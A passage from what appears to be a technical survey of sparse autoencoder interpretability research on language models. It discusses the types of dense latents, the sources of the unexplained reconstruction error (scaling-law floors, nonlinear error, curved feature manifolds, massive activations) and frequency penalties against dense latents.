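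Sun and colleagues took the 10 directions with the least effect and measured how much of each latent's encoder vector lies in them. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B would have about 7% of its length there. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents (about 65 of 16,384) had more than 20% of their encoder vector's length there, and 75% of those latents were dense.

By the usual standards these latents look like noise, because people can't interpret them from the text that activates them, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless ones that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

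Dense latents that write to the nullspace of the unembedding matrix can still affect predictions through RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before unembedding. Suppose the part of the stream outside the nullspace has length 3 and the part inside it has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces the outside part to 0.6. Without the nullspace part, the outside part would have length 1. If the scores of the two leading tokens would then differ by 3, adding the nullspace part reduces the difference to 1.8. In a choice between just those two tokens, the probability of the favourite falls from 95% to 86%. The model can therefore become less confident by writing to directions that don't favour any token.

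To test for this mechanism, Sun and colleagues fixed the residual stream's component along a latent's decoder vector at its value in the SAE's decoder bias. They measured the change in entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen latents. The strongest effect came from a latent whose activation, combined with that of its opposite partner, closely tracked the model's entropy on ordinary text. Fixing the component along this pair's direction made the model more confident, as expected from this mechanism.

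They then repeated the ablation with RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed at its original value. If the direction works through rescaling, the effect should mostly disappear, and it did become much smaller. This is the strongest evidence that a dense latent captures something the model uses, because they predicted a specific mechanism and then tested it by blocking it.

Ablating some nullspace latents hardly changed the entropy, so the evidence covers only part of the class. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents may track other signals, such as attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention even when their content isn't relevant. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* had already linked dense latents to the nullspace of the unembedding matrix, but it shares authors with Sun and colleagues' later paper.

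### Alphabet latents

Alphabet latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. They concern the next token, unlike the first-letter latents in the absorption experiments, which concern the current one. Sun and colleagues multiplied each decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to find the 100 tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the 90% cut-off on one of these lists. Only 21 of them were dense, but they make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents.

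A latent associated with T fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens begin with that letter. Narrower latents fire much less often. One that favours tokens beginning with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens. This looks like feature splitting, with some latents covering a whole letter and others a longer prefix.

Only RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix follow layer 25, so the decoder vector shows quite directly how a latent affects the scores, but not what makes it fire. The latent for U is active on 11% of tokens, far more than the share of English words that begin with U. It must often fire when the next word begins with something else, perhaps suppressing words that begin with U or slightly boosting them among many candidates.

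Alphabet latents may also show how an SAE can learn a dense latent when the model has no corresponding dense feature. If tokens with the same first letter have similar directions in the unembedding matrix, predictions of many T words would share a component, and one latent could represent it. The model would then be making many specific predictions, without necessarily having a feature for "the next token begins with T". The test on decoder vectors can't show whether the model has such a feature.

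### A real direction with arbitrary latents

The principal-component latents are the hardest class to interpret. Delisle and Tan's work suggests that their direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values that early layers write into a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first. These values help create attention sinks and can put most of the activation variance along one direction. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the norm of the residual stream is more than ten times larger at the first position than elsewhere, except in the earliest layers and the last.

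The first-token latent in GPT-2 Small also responds to the first token position. Its direction reflects a signal in the model, but its density is partly an artefact if its many weak activations on other tokens are interference.

Delisle and Tan show that an SAE's training can also determine which latents represent a real direction. Suppose the dominant direction is the first axis of a plane and the activation is $(3, 0)$. One latent with decoder vector $(1, 0)$ reproduces it with an activation of 3. Two latents with decoder vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ also reproduce it with activations of 2.5 each, because their components along the second axis cancel. Both solutions have zero error, so TopK doesn't distinguish between them as long as the budget allows two active latents. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its activation is 3, while the pair's activations add up to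 5.

They trained TopK SAEs with different random seeds on ten language models. Each model had between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with the dominant direction, and almost none of these recurred in another run. Latents closely aligned with it recurred in every run. Gemma 2 2B had two such latents, which may correspond to the opposite pair that Sun and colleagues found.

A test that added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss supported the explanation. In GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error and sparsity changed by less than 1%. The training objective therefore caused the instability, even though the direction came from the model.

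This is only indirect evidence about dense latents, because Delisle and Tan sort latents by alignment instead of density. In Llama-3.1-8B, the partly aligned latents fire almost exclusively on the first token, so they aren't dense. The effect was also weak in the Gemma models, the source of most of the evidence on what dense latents do.

The work does show that a latent can appear important in a causal test because removing it disrupts a cancellation inside the SAE. In the two-latent example, setting the first latent to zero leaves $(1.5, -2)$, which has a large component along an axis where the original activation had none. In four models, the components outside the dominant direction accounted for 88% to 100% of the harm done by ablating the most important latents. Sun and colleagues' entropy test avoids this problem because it changes the residual stream directly rather than an SAE's reconstruction.

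The opposite pairs are another case in which the SAE splits a direction that is present in the language model. In Dorrell's one-dimensional model, even perfect training would produce these pairs, so the less dense partner needn't be an optimisation failure. Dorrell also cites Sun and colleagues' finding that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations.

### Anthropic's ten densest features

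Anthropic examined the ten densest features in its cross-layer transcoder and found a plausible interpretation for six of them. This result adds evidence from another model and an architecture related to sparse autoencoders.

The feature for content words resembles the meaningful-word latents in Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic itself compares it to a group of latents for phrase-level meaning that Sun and colleagues described in their earlier paper. Anthropic found no clear counterparts in that paper for its other dense features. Some difference is to be expected, since a transcoder isn't trained to reproduce the residual stream.

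Anthropic was surprised to find dense features in a dictionary of 30 million features. One might have expected feature splitting to divide a dense feature for commas, for example, into many rarer features for commas in particular contexts. Because this didn't happen, the team suspects that all ten dense features have some interpretable role. That inference goes beyond the evidence, since a feature could also remain dense because splitting it wouldn't improve the training loss.

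The interpretations come from reading examples of text that activates each feature. Anthropic published them as informal notes and asked readers to treat them like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The interpretations show that people can find patterns in many dense features, but not that the model uses those patterns as the labels suggest.

### The unexplained majority

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they don't claim that all the others are meaningful. They describe their cut-offs as reasonable choices for illustration. When a latent passes more than one test, they assign it to the class whose test they trust most.

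Some dense latents may be noisy combinations of sparse features. Suppose 200 independent features each occur on 0.2% of tokens, and their directions all share a small component. At least one of these features is present on $1 - 0.998^{200}$, or 33%, of tokens. A latent that detects the shared component would then be dense, even though each feature is rare.

The ablation experiment can't rule this out, because removing the shared component would prevent the latent from returning, just as removing a truly dense feature would. To distinguish the two, researchers could check whether the sparse latents active on a token predict the dense latent's activation there. If they do, the dense latent may add little information. But a strong correlation wouldn't be conclusive, because a dense feature such as position also affects which sparse features are likely to occur.

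The variation between seeds also suggests that some of the unexplained latents may be mixtures of properties that already have names. Even the sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents may be mixtures, since each correlates with both kinds of boundary.

The classes also come from one model and one SAE per layer, so they cover only one width and one sparsity level at each layer. Sun and colleagues found the opposite pairs in GPT-2 Small and in TopK SAEs too, but didn't repeat the full set of functional tests there. It is therefore unclear whether another model would have the same classes or a larger share of unexplained dense latents.

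## What is in the variance that remains unexplained?

The SAE error contains features that the SAE has not learned. It probably also contains dense information that a few latents can't represent, and mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. A linear map from the activation predicts between 15% and 72% of the error vector. At the middle layers of two Gemma models, the part that the map can't predict hardly shrinks as SAEs get wider, so training larger SAEs may not remove it.

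### The floor in OpenAI's scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the normalised squared error, which is the FVU of the rescaled activations they used. For width $n$ and $k$ active latents, the formula is

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k).$$

The first term falls as the SAE gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width, so it acts as a floor. The published constants give these values:

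| Width | Active latents | Part that falls with width | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With 32 active latents, the floor makes up two thirds of the error at the larger width. Halving the other third would take about 70 times as many latents.

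Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one made their formula fit much better. They suggested that activations may contain other structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Noise has no recurring directions to learn, so extra latents help very little. If an SAE has to reconstruct random noise in 2,304 dimensions with one active latent, the best of 16,384 random directions captures about 0.7% of the noise's squared length, and the best of a million captures about 1%.

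The floor is an extrapolation from the widths of the trained SAEs. In principle the error can always fall further, since an infinitely wide SAE could memorise every activation. The question is why part of the error falls too slowly to notice. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has derived such floors from the interference between superposed features.

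### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error by trying to predict it from the activation. For an SAE error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, they fitted two linear regressions:

$$\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert_2^2 \approx \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c, \qquad \mathbf{e} \approx B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}.$$

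The regression on the left predicts only the size of the error (its squared norm), while the one on the right predicts the whole vector. The predicted vector, $B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}$, is the linear error, and whatever it misses is the nonlinear error. To express the nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance, they add the linear prediction to the reconstruction and measure what is still missing:

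$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\; \hat{\mathbf{x}} + B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}\big),$$

where $R^2$ is the fraction of variance explained, averaged over the vector's coordinates.

If an SAE has no latents for some direction, its error along that direction is the activation's component along it. For example, an SAE that ignores the second coordinate turns $(3, 2)$ into $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ into $(1, 0)$. The errors are $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 5)$, which a linear map can reproduce exactly by copying the second coordinate. A linear map can't exactly reproduce the error from a latent that fires on the wrong tokens, because whether the latent fires depends on a threshold.

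Engels and colleagues tested 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the models and discarded the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested them on the rest. They compared width and L0 mainly at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, where Gemma Scope has the most SAEs.

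### How predictable is the error?

The linear regression generally explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the size of the error. It did worse in the first and last few layers. Except in the earliest layers, the activation predicted the size of the error much better than simpler measures such as the token's identity, the norm of the activation, or the model's loss on that token.

The explained share of the error vector ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a higher L0. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half of the error vector. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that their figure is an average over coordinates. A coordinate with little error counts as much as one with a lot, so the figure isn't the share of the error's total variance.

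Shrinkage would also make the error linearly predictable. If the regression were only correcting for shrinkage, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, so shrinkage does not fully explain the predictability. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) later found almost no systematic shrinkage in Gemma Scope SAEs.

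At a fixed L0, the linear error shrank as SAEs got wider, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. This was true on average and for individual tokens. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error. The nonlinear error was most clearly constant across widths at the two middle layers. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, it fell somewhat with width, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there to measure the trend well.

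Wider SAEs also have large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones. For SAEs at layer 20 with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues predicted a wider SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a narrower SAE's squared error on that token by a constant. The predictions were accurate overall, though they got worse as the difference in width grew.

### A model with three kinds of error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component:

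$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \mathbf{f}_i + \mathrm{Dense}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength, which is zero on most tokens. The dense component could be noise or any structure that doesn't fit into a few directions. They assume that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, but only approximately, as $\hat{w}_i \hat{\mathbf{f}}_i$. The error then has three parts:

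$$\mathbf{e} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i \mathbf{f}_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i \mathbf{f}_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{\mathbf{f}}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} .$$

| Part of the error | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Absent features | The size of the error is predictable, and the linear error shrinks with width |
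| Dense component | The fitted total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error seems to remain even at very large widths |
| Introduced error | The nonlinear error hardly changes with width |

The size of the error is evidence for missing features because a dot product with a fixed vector can predict the squared norm of a sparse sum of orthogonal features. Suppose two features with orthogonal unit directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ always have sizes 2 and 3 when they are present. The dot product of $\mathbf{a} = 2\mathbf{f}_1 + 3\mathbf{f}_2$ with the activation is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, which is exactly the activation's squared norm in each case. The prediction becomes approximate when features overlap or vary in strength.

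There is also direct evidence that large SAEs miss features. O'Neill and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can name every London borough, but Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

The evidence for the dense component is weaker. It depends on extending two fitted curves well beyond the widest SAE, and on assuming that no linear map can predict the introduced error. If a linear map can predict some of that error, Engels and colleagues overestimate the dense component.

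### Testing the method on known errors

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Engels and colleagues built a test from an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They took its reconstructions and treated them as the activations, since a reconstruction is by definition a sparse sum of known vectors. They then passed these through the SAE again and created each kind of error deliberately:

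- To simulate absent features, they masked some of the latents.
- To simulate the dense component, they added Gaussian noise to the input.
- To simulate introduced error, they added Gaussian noise to the output.

The method separated the two kinds of noise well. The table shows the correlation between the amount of noise added and the amount the method estimated.

| | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
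|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method failed when random vectors replaced the SAE's vectors. In this test, artificial activations were generated from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and some of the vectors were removed to simulate absent features. No noise was added, so the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have explained the same share of the variance however many vectors were missing. Instead, the share followed a parabola and was lowest when an intermediate number of vectors was missing.

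A short calculation accounts for the parabola. Suppose the absent features contribute a fraction $f$ of the variance, and both the absent and the learned features are spread evenly over all directions. A linear map then has no way to tell them apart. Its best prediction of the error is $f\mathbf{x}$, which leaves a fraction

$$f(1-f)$$

of the activation's variance unexplained. At $f = 0.5$, a quarter of the variance would count as nonlinear error, even though all of it comes from ordinary linear features that the SAE hasn't learned.

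Errors in the Gemma models don't fit this extreme case, in which the prediction $f\mathbf{x}$ points in the same direction as the activation. The measured cosine similarity was about 0.5. The formula also implies that the nonlinear error, which is just the error that a linear map failed to predict, should shrink as a wider SAE learns more features. If $f$ fell from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, the nonlinear error would fall from 0.21 to 0.16. The roughly constant error at middle layers is evidence that absent features don't make up most of it, though they could still be a substantial part.

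### Do the two parts differ?

If the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, it should be harder for a new SAE to learn. Engels and colleagues tested this with an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, and its linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal in size. They trained one new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59.

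They also had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations for 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use them to predict when the latents would fire. The predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the latents trained on linear error.

Both differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that error may contain a good deal of sparse structure. Training an SAE on noise with the same covariance would show how much of the 41% an SAE can explain when there is no sparse structure to learn.

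The linear and nonlinear errors differed more in how well their sizes could be predicted from the activation. Across all the SAEs, the size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict. This fits the idea that the nonlinear error is not mainly a sum of sparse features.

The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. For SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy loss this removed. Each error removed an amount roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have removed slightly more.

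### Would a better encoder help?

An SAE's encoder may activate the wrong latents, or activate latents at the wrong strengths, even when its decoder contains the right directions. To measure how much error this causes, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds each reconstruction step by step, adding latents that reduce the remaining error. Such methods are called inference-time optimisation because they search for the best activations separately for each token. For a fair comparison, gradient pursuit used the same number of latents on each token as the original encoder.

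Gradient pursuit reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suspect that it mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. The result makes it less likely that poor encoding explains the nonlinear error, but doesn't rule this out, because gradient pursuit is greedy and may miss the best combination of latents.

If the encoder isn't the cause, the introduced error must come mostly from the decoder's directions or from the limit on active latents. Both are plausible because an SAE with too low an L0 learns mixed directions, and raising L0 reduces the nonlinear error.

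SAE reconstructions of the inputs to layer 20 (the residual stream at layer 19 and the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers) explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20, and between 6% and 10% of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is calculated by subtracting that reconstruction from the activation, so the two are bound to be related.

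### Training on medical text only

The three-part model predicts that an SAE will have fewer absent features when the data contains fewer features to learn. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs.

The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance at every L0. Their error was also less linearly predictable, as expected from the model. Many of their latents tracked specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison mostly tracked common words such as "often" and "used".

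The nonlinear error, however, was larger than in Gemma Scope. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs learn most of the linear structure and leave a smaller but more purely nonlinear remainder. The total error did get smaller, but the three-part model doesn't explain why the nonlinear part would grow. The SAEs' directions may have been less accurate because as many as a million latents were trained on only 50 million tokens.

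The comparison also favours the medical SAEs, because Gemma Scope has to cover every topic and medical exam questions have an unusually uniform format. The comparison is good evidence that SAEs trained on general text lack many specialised features, but weaker evidence that a reasonably sized SAE can learn every feature a domain requires.

### Curved features

Some features occupy more than one dimension. For example, language models can represent the days of the week on a circle. Researchers call such features manifolds, and an SAE may need many latents to represent one accurately.

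Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether manifolds could use up latents that would otherwise learn new features. In small experiments, they trained L1 SAEs on points on a circle. The loss kept falling as the SAEs used dozens of latents, each covering a short arc.

They then modelled training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

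| | Total loss falls as | Features learned grow as |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N$ |
| β < α | $N^{-\beta}$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

Here $N$ is the SAE's width. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an SAE with 100 times as many latents learns only about 40 times as many features. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

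This would explain why many features are still missing from very wide SAEs. But Michaud and colleagues don't claim this happens in practice, because nobody knows the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a real model. When the points in their experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped improving after relatively few latents. If real manifolds vary in the same way, they may not take many latents away from other features.

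*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) connects the floor to curvature. A few latents can only span a flat surface, so they leave an error on a curved manifold. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent line is off by about 0.02 at a distance of 0.2, and by 0.005 at half that distance. Doubling the number of latents on a circle halves the width of the patch that each flat piece covers, which reduces the error to a quarter. On a ten-dimensional surface, halving the width of every patch takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many patches, and the error falls so slowly that it can look like a floor.

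To test this, they trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds, varying curvature and number of dimensions independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, while curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, which is easy to do with 32 active latents when a manifold has at most 16 dimensions.

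Zaher and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. They could estimate a floor at only six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. Three layers would be in this order by chance one time in six, so they call this evidence only suggestive. Gemma Scope's training budgets also vary with width, which could distort the estimated floors and the trend in nonlinear error.

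Curvature could explain why nonlinear error persists, because the gap between a curve and its tangent is not a linear function of position. Nobody has yet measured how much of the nonlinear error in a language model comes from known manifolds.

### Many weak components

Sparsity can also prevent an SAE from representing information even when it has learned the relevant directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple model in which an activation has two parts. One is a stable cue along a single direction, such as a word that often appears in reasoning. The other has average total size $b$, spread randomly over $p$ directions, and might represent the many ways to phrase the same argument.

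They assume that the dictionary contains every one of these directions exactly, and that the activations minimise the L1 loss. As in the one-latent calculation, the penalty turns any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ into zero. A typical component of the spread-out part has size $b/\sqrt{p}$, so most of them fall below this cut-off when $p$ is large. The fraction of that part's squared size that the SAE retains is at most

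$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{p}}{2b}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cut-off is 0.1:

| Directions | Typical size along each | Most that the SAE can retain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.3% |

A cue of size 1 keeps an activation of 0.9, whose square is 81% of the cue's squared size. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

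The proof gives a reason why a dense component would stay in the error however wide the SAE is, since the dictionary in the proof is already perfect. It doesn't explain the nonlinear error, because when the SAE drops the spread-out part almost entirely, the error is the activation's component in those directions, which a linear map can predict.

Ma and colleagues describe their model as simplified and use it to motivate experiments rather than to estimate the error in real SAEs. In those experiments, they examined latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents fired when they inserted a few words associated with the latents into text without reasoning. This is consistent with SAEs capturing those words rather than the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is in the SAE error.

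### When a low FVU hides a large error

FVU can also make the unexplained part look much smaller than it is. SAEs reconstruct the first principal component almost perfectly, and massive activations can put most of the variance there. If that component contains a fraction $w_1$ of the variance, Delisle and Tan show that

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{other directions}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1} .$$

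Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that one direction. For the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, where $w_1$ is 0.78, the true error in the other directions is about 4.5 times the reported FVU. In Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice as large.

Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training reduced this error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Massive activations therefore explain why reported FVUs can be so low, but they don't account for most of the remaining error.

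This problem probably affects the results of Engels and colleagues less, because they discarded the first 200 tokens of each text and massive activations often occur on the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. They also averaged over coordinates, so a few coordinates with huge values can't dominate the score.

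### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors are "pathological". According to Engels and colleagues, he found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the model's cross-entropy loss more than a random change of the same size. Zaher and colleagues describe the difference as several-fold, varying by layer. If SAE errors are especially harmful, SAEs may be systematically missing what the model relies on most.

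Later work disputed the use of random directions as the comparison for SAE errors. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and then Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, instead changed activations along the difference between two real activations. The SAE errors did not have an unusually large effect compared with these changes.

The likely reason is that a random direction is a weak baseline. It spreads a change evenly over thousands of dimensions, including many in which activations barely vary and to which the model may hardly respond. The difference between two real activations lies in directions that the model does use, and so does most of an SAE error, because the error consists of parts of the activation that the SAE failed to reproduce.

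The later comparison suggests that SAE errors are about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. The errors still do a lot of harm. GPT-4's predictions, for example, are much worse with OpenAI's largest SAE in place.

Studies of circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes an output, also show that the errors matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment in which removing the SAE errors in the residual stream severely disrupted a circuit. It also reports that with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents for an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, still passed through error terms.

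## How do dense latents bear on the unexplained variance, and what happens if they are removed?

Dense latents and part of the SAE error can have the same source. If the residual stream varies along some direction on every token, an SAE represents strong variation with dense latents and leaves weak variation in its error. A penalty on how often latents fire can remove nearly all dense latents while making reconstruction only slightly worse. It isn't clear whether the information the dense latents carried moves to latents that fire less often or into the error.

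### Two meanings of "dense"

Dense latents span only a few of the residual stream's dimensions. The SAE encodes the information in that subspace, so the reconstruction includes it.

The error model of Engels and colleagues includes a dense component, defined as structure that doesn't fit into a few directions. They assume an SAE can't learn any of it, so all of it ends up in the error.

An SAE with many dense latents therefore doesn't necessarily have a large dense component in its error. JumpReLU SAEs have more latents above the 10% cut-off than Gated SAEs, yet they harmed Gemma 2 9B's predictions less at the same L0.

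### The same signal at three thresholds

For example, an opposite pair of latents might represent a signal $s$ along one direction, where $s$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. One latent fires when $s$ is above a threshold $\theta$, and the other when $s$ is below $-\theta$.

Without shrinkage, as in a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, the pair reproduces $s$ exactly whenever it fires. An L1 penalty also lowers every activation by $\theta$, because the threshold and the shrinkage both equal $\lambda/2$. With $t = \theta/\sigma$, the share of the signal's variance that remains unexplained is

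$$V(t) = 2\Phi(t) - 1 - 2t\,\varphi(t) \quad \text{without shrinkage}, \qquad V(t) + 2t^2\big(1 - \Phi(t)\big) \quad \text{with it},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Threshold | Tokens on which the pair fires | Density of each latent | Variance left, no shrinkage | Variance left, L1 shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
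| 0.5σ | 62% | 31% | 3% | 19% |
| 1σ | 32% | 16% | 20% | 52% |
| 2σ | 5% | 2% | 74% | 92% |

Training for a lower L0 raises the threshold, which moves the same signal from dense latents into the error. With the threshold at 2σ, neither latent counts as dense any more, so the density histogram looks better, but about three quarters of the signal's variance is unexplained even without shrinkage.

The threshold also affects whether the error looks linear in $s$. Without shrinkage and with a threshold of 1σ, a signal of 0.9σ leaves an error of 0.9σ, while a signal of 1.1σ leaves none. A straight line can't fit that drop well, so the best linear prediction from $s$ explains only 20% of the error's variance. With L1 shrinkage, the error rises to 1σ and stays there for all larger signals, and a straight line explains 90% of its variance.

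So without shrinkage, 80% of the remainder at 1σ would count as nonlinear error, even though the signal is a single linear direction that the SAE has learned perfectly. Nonlinear error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the language model has nonlinear features.

The no-shrinkage figures apply better to Gemma Scope, because JumpReLU SAEs are less prone to shrinkage than L1 SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but a reconstruction missing 19% of the squared length would be that much shorter even without shrinkage.

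The illustration fits two patterns in the nonlinear error of real SAEs. First, raising L0 reduces that error. In the illustration, lowering the threshold from 1σ to 0.5σ raises L0 and cuts the nonlinear part from 16% of the signal's variance to 3%. Second, widening an SAE at a fixed L0 hardly reduces the error at the middle layers of two Gemma models. Extra width wouldn't help in the illustration either, unless it also lowered the threshold, because the dictionary already contains the right direction. We don't know how much of the nonlinear error in a real model arises this way.

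### Concentrated and spread-out variation

The two meanings of "dense" are easier to relate if the threshold stays fixed and the signal changes. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a dense signal has a total variance of 4, either along one direction or divided equally among several. Each direction has its own opposite pair, and there is no shrinkage.

| Directions | Standard deviation along each | Density of each latent | Average active latents | Variance left |
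|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.6 | 3% |
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.7 | 74% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.004 | 99.9% |

A signal along one direction produces two dense latents and almost no error. When the same amount of variance is spread across 64 directions, it produces no dense latents and almost all of it ends up in the error, even though the dictionary contains every direction. This resembles the result that Ma and colleagues proved for L1 SAEs. The dense latents and the dense component may therefore be two ends of a range, with an SAE encoding only the most concentrated part of the model's dense information.

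Researchers could test this by projecting the SAE error onto the subspace of the dense latents, for several SAEs that differ only in L0. If the account is right, lowering L0 should increase the error in that subspace as the dense latents become rarer.

The existing measurements are less direct. Sun and colleagues removed the dense subspace, retrained, and compared the densities of the latents, but that comparison doesn't show how much error lay in the subspace. Engels and colleagues split the error by whether a linear map could predict it, not by direction. The first principal component is the only dense direction with a known error. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly, as the first row of the table would suggest for a very strong signal.

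### Google DeepMind's frequency penalty

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* observes that an L0 penalty controls only the average density of latents. If $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch on which latent $i$ fires, the average L0 penalty on that batch is $\lambda \sum_i f_i$. Ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens add 0.5 to this sum, and so do one latent that fires on 41% and nine that each fire on 1%. TopK SAEs have the same limitation, because $k$ fixes the total but not how it is distributed across latents. Neither method therefore stops dense latents from forming when they are useful to an SAE, though this doesn't explain why they are useful.

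The team therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Written out, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \left( f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0} \right),$$

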